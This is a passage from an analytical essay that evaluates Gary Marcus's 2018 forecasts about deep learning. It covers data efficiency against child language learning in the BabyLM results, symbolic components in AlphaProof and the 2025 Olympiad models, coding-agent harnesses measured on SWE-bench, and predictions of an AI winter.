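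Both tests used models from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But rearranging the prompt doesn't easily fix the problem. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve methods on the CL-bench tasks and found only limited gains over giving the model all the material. The tasks are also much harder than Marcus's example, because the material averages about 10,000 tokens and most people would need a long time to master it.

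### How much text goes into a model

The data that goes into producing a model is a different matter. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) gives figures for both sides of the comparison. A 13-year-old may have heard only about 100 million words, while Meta trained Llama 3, a model from 2024, on approximately 15 trillion tokens. An English token is about three-quarters of a word on average, so that is roughly 11 trillion words:

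11 trillion ÷ 100 million = 110,000

Hearing that much at a child's pace would take well over a million years. The same paper describes the gap as a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. That may fit older models, but the paper's own figures give a factor of more than 100,000. Companies rarely publish how much data they use to train today's leading models, but the amount is unlikely to be smaller.

Much of this text teaches the model facts about chemistry, law or programming that no 13-year-old knows, so the ratio exaggerates how much data a network needs to learn language alone. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests that need more directly. In its main track, entrants train a model on at most 100 million words. Since 2025 they have also had to keep the total training text, counting repeats, below a billion words. The organizers supply a collection of speech to children,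 conversations, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles, but entrants may choose their own texts.

Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues announced the current edition of BabyLM in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026). It adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. The main grammar test, BLiMP, uses sentence pairs such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score on the leaderboard was 80.75% on May 6, 2026.

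Other abilities lag far behind grammar. The table shows the results of one entry, a model from *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) that learns how to divide words into pieces.

| Test | What the model has to do | Guessing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical sentence | 50% | 78.2% |
| COMPS | Infer that a new kind of thing shares the properties of its category | 50% | 57.8% |
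| EWoK | Apply basic knowledge of the world | 50% | 55.4% |
| Entity tracking | Keep track of which objects are in which box | 20% | 22.3% |

The COMPS result is especially relevant because the test uses invented words, much as Marcus did with "schmister". A network trained on about as much language as a child hears does only slightly better than chance at the kind of inference his example requires.

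*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries matched a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama on grammar but still fell short of people on broader tests of language understanding. No entry in the main track beat the previous year's winner on the language tasks. In a related study, models trained on 100 million words did far worse than children at recognizing when a speaker breaks the conventions of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer.

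### Getting more out of limited data

Researchers have found several ways to help networks learn more from a small amount of text. The most successful BabyLM entries usually change the network's design or its training task rather than the order of the training texts. For example, the 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was trained to predict hidden words, with a focus on those it predicted least well.

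Better text helps too. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, used a large language model to summarize the English training texts and translate them into Dutch and Chinese. Their model scored 11 points above its baseline and led the multilingual track when they submitted it. This doesn't quite show that a network can learn well from little data, because the model that rewrote the texts was trained on an enormous amount of data.

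Video games show a much larger improvement. DeepMind's 2015 Atari system, which Marcus used as an example of data hunger, had played each game for the equivalent of about 38 days. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues presented EfficientZero, which learned to predict the results of its moves and used the predictions to plan ahead. It started from scratch, and after about two hours of play per game, its median score on 26 Atari games was slightly higher than that of human testers who had practiced for about as long. However, an Atari game is much easier to learn than a language because it has fixed rules and a score that shows how well the player is doing.

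### What a child starts with

The comparison with children may be unfair to networks, because evolution shaped children's brains and children learn from seeing and handling things as well as from words.

Marcus would accept the point about evolution and see it as a reason to study the innate machinery of the human mind, such as its ways of representing objects, space and time, which he recommended as a source of ideas for AI. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) describes an attempt to give a network a comparable head start by training it on other structured data before any language.

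The human genome, however, is too small to hold a substitute for the text that children never see. Its 3 billion or so letters would fill less than a gigabyte, while Llama 3's training text would fill about 60,000 gigabytes. Children must inherit something much more compact, such as a better way of learning. That makes the ratio a poor measure of how much children must get from evolution and childhood together, but it doesn't explain why networks need so much more text to make up for what they lack.

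Sight and action could account for more of the gap. LeCun has often pointed out that a young child takes in an enormous amount of data through the eyes, even compared with the text used to train a language model. This would fit the BabyLM results, in which networks learn grammar fairly well from text but very little about the physical world. Yet blind children also learn to speak fluently, so vision cannot be the whole explanation. Adding images to the training text has not helped much so far. No entry in BabyLM's image-and-text track beat the organizers' own models in 2024, nor did the only entry in 2025. The organizers suspect the image data they supplied was partly to blame.

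These differences help explain why networks need more text than children, but networks still need it. Marcus's forecast has therefore held for training a model, even with self-supervised learning. It has failed where a trained model learns something new from a short definition or a compact set of rules, though models are still unreliable with long documents.

The success also depends on large amounts of training data. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing BabyLM entries through prompts alone but found that 100 million words were too few for robust in-context learning. They cite earlier research in which the attention patterns needed for such learning appeared only after a network had been trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, an amount of language that a child would need at least 240 years to hear.

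## Did progress come from adding symbolic components?

Nobody can settle Marcus's fourth forecast, that AGI will need symbolic components, until someone builds AGI. But one can examine how much symbolic components contributed to the large improvements in some AI systems since 2018.

In the 2018 paper, Marcus proposed two ways of adding symbolic components. One was to join deep learning, which he considered excellent at classifying perceptual input, to separate symbolic systems that would handle inference and abstraction. The other was to build "microprocessor-like operations" into the networks themselves. A microprocessor has a fixed set of basic instructions, such as copying a value or comparing two values, and every program it runs combines them. Marcus thought networks would benefit from a richer set of such instructions. One of his examples was DeepMind's differentiable neural computer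 of 2016, a network that learns to store information in a separate memory and read it back.

### Three meanings of "symbolic"

People now use the word for at least three things, and the verdict on the forecast depends on which of them one counts.

Marcus's proposal to build microprocessor-like operations, meaning variables and rules, into neural networks has had the least success. Openly published language models such as Llama 3 have no separate memory for variables and no built-in rules of logic. Attention comes closest, since it can copy information from one position in a text to another regardless of content, but engineers were already using it for translation when Marcus wrote his paper. In *The Next Decade in AI*, he attributed the scarcity of symbols in neural network research to "sociological fact" rather than logical necessity.

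Outside tools stay separate from the network and exchange text with it. A code interpreter, for example, runs programs that a language model writes. If a user asks for the product of two 20-digit numbers, the model can write one line of Python, and the interpreter computes the exact answer with rules that work for any numbers. Proof checkers such as Lean are also outside tools. These tools manipulate symbols in Marcus's sense, because his paper gave lines of computer programs as an example.

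"Symbolic" can also refer to reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A model that writes "carry the 1" is using symbols, but the network produces every step by predicting the next token, and nothing forces it to obey the rules of arithmetic.

Marcus counts outside tools as symbolic components, along with much else. His *Five ways in which the last 3 months* treats the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as a success for neurosymbolic methods because its developers used fixed rules to check some of its answers during training. This is a very loose standard. A program also compared the 2012 ImageNet network's answers with the correct labels, and that network isn't generally called neurosymbolic.

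Marcus's academic version of the case is more careful. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) point out that a valid logical argument stays valid if you change the names in it, whereas language models often fail on slight variations of familiar problems. They infer that a logical solver separate from the language model is "unavoidable". They call the neurosymbolic approach "likely necessary" for progress, but not sufficient. In a footnote, they leave open whether adding a Python interpreter is neurosymbolic in the same way as adding a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a logical formula can be true. Much of Marcus's evidence from commercial products depends on the answer.

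*A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, uses a narrower definition. It includes a system only if symbolic structures with well-defined meanings "participate directly in learning or inference".

### How AlphaProof works

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof meets even that stricter definition. It writes mathematical proofs in Lean, and Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how the network and the checker work together:

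1. Lean gives the current state of the proof, which consists of the facts established so far and the goals that remain.
2. A network with 3 billion parameters reads this state and proposes several *tactics*, short commands that each advance the proof. It also estimates how many more steps the proof will take.
3. Lean tries to carry out each tactic. If a tactic works, Lean returns the new state.
4. A search program decides which state to explore next, favoring those that the network rates as promising. If a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the system has to prove all of them.
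5. When no goals remain, the core of Lean checks the complete proof.

Suppose the task is to prove that for any whole number *n*, there is a larger prime number. The network might suggest looking at the smallest prime factor of *n*! + 1, where *n*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Dividing *n*! + 1 by any number from 2 to *n* leaves a remainder of 1, so this prime factor must be larger than *n*. Lean can verify each step, but the idea of using *n*! + 1 has to come from the network.

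AlphaProof's network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 steps in proofs written by people. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove about 80 million Lean statements, which a version of Google's Gemini had translated from roughly a million problems. The team trained the network further on its successful attempts.

Lean stayed the same during this practice, and only the network improved. The final version solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 search steps per problem, which earlier versions couldn't match even with far more searching. So better symbolic machinery does not explain the gains during training. But the network could not have practiced on millions of unsolved statements without a checker to verify its proofs. Marcus's description of two complementary parts is accurate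 for this system, at least.

### The Olympiad with and without a proof checker

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which secondary-school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024 AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that people first had to translate the problems into formal language and that some solutions took up to three days.

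In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) welcomed the result as proof that neural networks and symbols "can be profitably combined". He also objected that the system needed human translators and so was not fully autonomous.

A year later Google got a better score without AlphaProof. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that a version of Gemini solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points. The model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the time limit. An experimental OpenAI model solved the same five problems and got the same score.

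The contest is useful evidence only if neither model had symbolic tools. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that OpenAI's system worked without the internet or mathematical software, and that three former medalists graded its proofs. Google's announcement doesn't mention tools. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes that Google's model had no tools or internet access either, and that neither company used Lean. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's answers but did not inspect its system, so outsiders have to rely on what the companies disclosed.

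Google gave its model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints, and let it explore several approaches at once, but none of these aids is a logical solver.

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis were impressed, but in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (Marcus 2025), they noted that 26 students beat both systems and complained that neither company had explained its design. They suspected from the odd style of OpenAI's proofs that its system was not simply a standard language model, but they did not call either system neurosymbolic.

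The 2025 results are strong evidence against the view that difficult reasoning requires a separate solver. However, Google trained its model partly on theorem-proving data, some of which a proof checker may have helped to produce. The models also wrote out long reasoning, which counts as symbolic under a broad definition. Large projects in 2026, such as the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, also used Lean again.

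### Claude Code and the software around a model

Marcus's best-known recent example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose source code leaked in 2026. That April, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus described print.ts, a 3,167-line piece of the program that consists largely of IF-THEN rules, with 486 branch points and conditions nested up to 12 levels deep. He argued that the founders of symbolic AI would have recognized it at once, although he also called the symbolic code "a mess". His main claim was that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling" (making models bigger and training them on more data) but because it is neurosymbolic.

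This program is a *harness*, the ordinary software that runs a model's tools, feeds the results back to the model and controls its working loop. Every usable AI system needs such software, so if any harness counts as a symbolic component, a future AGI will almost certainly have one and the forecast can hardly fail. Browning and LeCun had already dismissed a similar argument in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* in 2022. They considered it just "semantics" whether the code needed to run a deep learning system makes it a hybrid.

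The number of branch points doesn't measure how much the harness contributes, either, because much of a long program may deal with things like permissions and interruptions. A better method is to change the harness while keeping the model the same, and then do the reverse.

SWE-bench makes both comparisons possible. Each task gives an AI system a real problem report from an open-source software project, along with the project's code. The system has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. In 2024 John Yang and colleagues at Princeton ran one model, GPT-4 Turbo, on 300 of these tasks in three ways:

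| What GPT-4 Turbo had | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Relevant files, and one attempt to write the fix | 2.7% |
| A plain command line, for running programs and reading the results | 11% |
| Special commands for searching, viewing and editing files | 18% |

The same research group later released mini-SWE-agent, a harness whose core is about 100 lines of Python. It gives every model only a plain command line. On 500 tasks that people had checked, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024 solved about 22%, and its GPT-5 from 2025 solved 65%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved about 74%.

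Using a better model in the same tiny harness raised the score by more than 40 percentage points, while adding the special commands raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by seven. The figures are not exactly comparable, because the two sets of tasks differ and newer models may have seen some of the published fixes in training. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the claim that coding agents improved because of their harnesses rather than their models.

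The first two rows of the table give Marcus a better argument. Letting GPT-4 Turbo run programs roughly quadrupled its score, and mini-SWE-agent lets every model run programs too. An agent that couldn't run code would be much worse at programming, as would a human. The evidence supports giving networks access to symbolic tools, but it doesn't show that networks need hundreds of hand-written rules to direct them.

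### Has Marcus changed his claim?

Some people in online discussions accuse Marcus of moving the goalposts. They argue that he spent years calling language models the wrong approach and now says that a language model with a code interpreter is what he wanted all along.

Marcus wrote in 2018 that deep learning should be one tool among many, and that the right move "may be to integrate" it with symbolic systems. A network that calls a separate program fits this description well. But the paper's examples of progress were networks with memories, interpreters or discrete operations built in or closely attached, and did not include ordinary control software.

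His later statements are harder to reconcile. In July 2024 he wrote that generative AI would "soon flame out" and that language models would never work reliably in the general form many people hoped for. In the same essay he suggested using them as components of larger systems, so he had not ruled out something like Claude Code. He also wrote, "There can be no path to AGI without neurosymbolic AI", whereas in 2018 he had said only "may be". Since 2018 he has stated his conclusion more firmly, but he also accepts more kinds of systems as confirming it. The critics are right that the claim has become much easier to satisfy, but wrong that he once rejected any role for neural networks.

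### What LeCun conceded

In 2022 Yann LeCun, who had called the 2018 paper "mostly wrong", began to say similar things. He told the news site ZDNet that current deep learning methods were "necessary but not sufficient" and lacked "essential pieces". Marcus responded with seven pairs of quotations to show that LeCun was repeating him without credit.

Marcus paired remarks by LeCun with his own, and some of the pairs match closely. For example, both men compared deep learning to a ladder that could not reach the moon, Marcus in 2012 and LeCun ten years later. Other pairs are a stretch, such as LeCun's remark that reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, would never be enough for intelligence and Marcus's remark that an Atari program had not really learned the concept of a wall. Marcus had good reason to feel vindicated about deep learning's limits, but LeCun had not adopted his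 proposal to add symbolic components.

LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning agreed with Marcus that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, but disagreed about where the ability should come from. They saw symbols as cultural inventions for communicating and working together, which people learn to use and a network could learn to use too. They argued that a built-in symbolic module would force all reasoning through an unnecessary bottleneck. They admitted that the networks of the day were unreliable. For example, the image generator DALL-E sometimes drew a pink beagle when asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel.

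In *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus replied that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". He accepted that symbol manipulation might be learnable but thought, partly because of his experiments with infants, that either the ability or a precursor to it must be innate. He sorted systems into three groups: those with symbol manipulation built in, those that can learn it, and those that cannot learn it fully even with suitable training. With some caveats, he put the deep learning systems of 2022 in the last group.

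That classification is more useful than the argument about who said what first, because later evidence is relevant to it. If the disclosures about the 2025 Olympiad are accurate, at least two models had learned to carry out long mathematical arguments without a built-in logic module. They seem to belong with the systems that can learn symbol manipulation, at least in mathematics, which favors LeCun. But Marcus can call them learned hybrids. Under that definition, even a network that learned everything from data would confirm his forecast, and it is hard to imagine a general intelligence that would refute it.

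LeCun's position has a weakness too. In 2024 he wrote that logical reasoning is incompatible with gradient-based learning because it is "discrete and non differentiable". Gradient descent needs a slope to follow, and a rule that returns only true or false has none. But AlphaProof's developers don't need to calculate a slope through Lean, the proof checker. They use Lean to check which attempts succeeded, then train the network on those.

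Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more skeptical of symbolic additions than LeCun. His "bitter lesson" is that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods based on human knowledge. Scientific American quotes him as saying that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". The move from AlphaProof to Gemini at the Olympiad fits his view, but the usefulness of the command line on SWE-bench fits it less well, unless one distinguishes general tools from hand-written knowledge.

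### A "local minimum" and an AI winter

Marcus also wrote in his 2018 paper that his greatest fear was that researchers would get trapped in a "local minimum" by settling on one convenient class of models. The term comes from gradient descent, where it means a solution that no small change can improve, although a much better one exists elsewhere.

Marcus also warned of an AI winter. The British government's Lighthill report of 1973 had judged AI too limited to be useful, and funding collapsed. He thought funding could collapse again if chatbots and driverless cars disappointed people. Driverless cars arrived years later than their makers had promised, but no general collapse followed.

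In July 2024, Marcus expected the generative AI bubble to begin to burst within 12 months and feared "an AI winter of sorts". In February 2025, he estimated in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into the idea that scaling would produce AGI, and he told readers to expect "a major correction, possibly soon".

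Investment rose instead, so the 12-month forecast was wrong. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $400 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2025, much of it for AI, and early in 2026 they planned to spend about $650 billion that year. High spending doesn't prove the investments will pay off, and a crash would do more damage now than in 2018. But a warning of a crash with no date has the same weakness as the paper's other forecasts.

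Marcus's warning about a local minimum has held up better as a description of where the money went. In *Not on the Best Path*, a 2025 interview with Hoffmann, Marcus said the field was "stuck in one corner" of the possible models and that venture capitalists wanted to invest only in language models. That was an exaggeration, since Google DeepMind was building hybrids and LeCun left Meta later that year to start a company working on a different kind of model. Language models did receive most of the attention, but they also kept improving, which would not be expected if the field were at a local minimum. Nobody knows what other approaches would have achieved with the same money.

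Marcus's complaint also conflicts with his later counting Code Interpreter as a neurosymbolic system. OpenAI was already offering Code Interpreter to ChatGPT subscribers in 2023. If it qualifies, the largest company in the field had begun adding symbolic components two years before Marcus said it was stuck.
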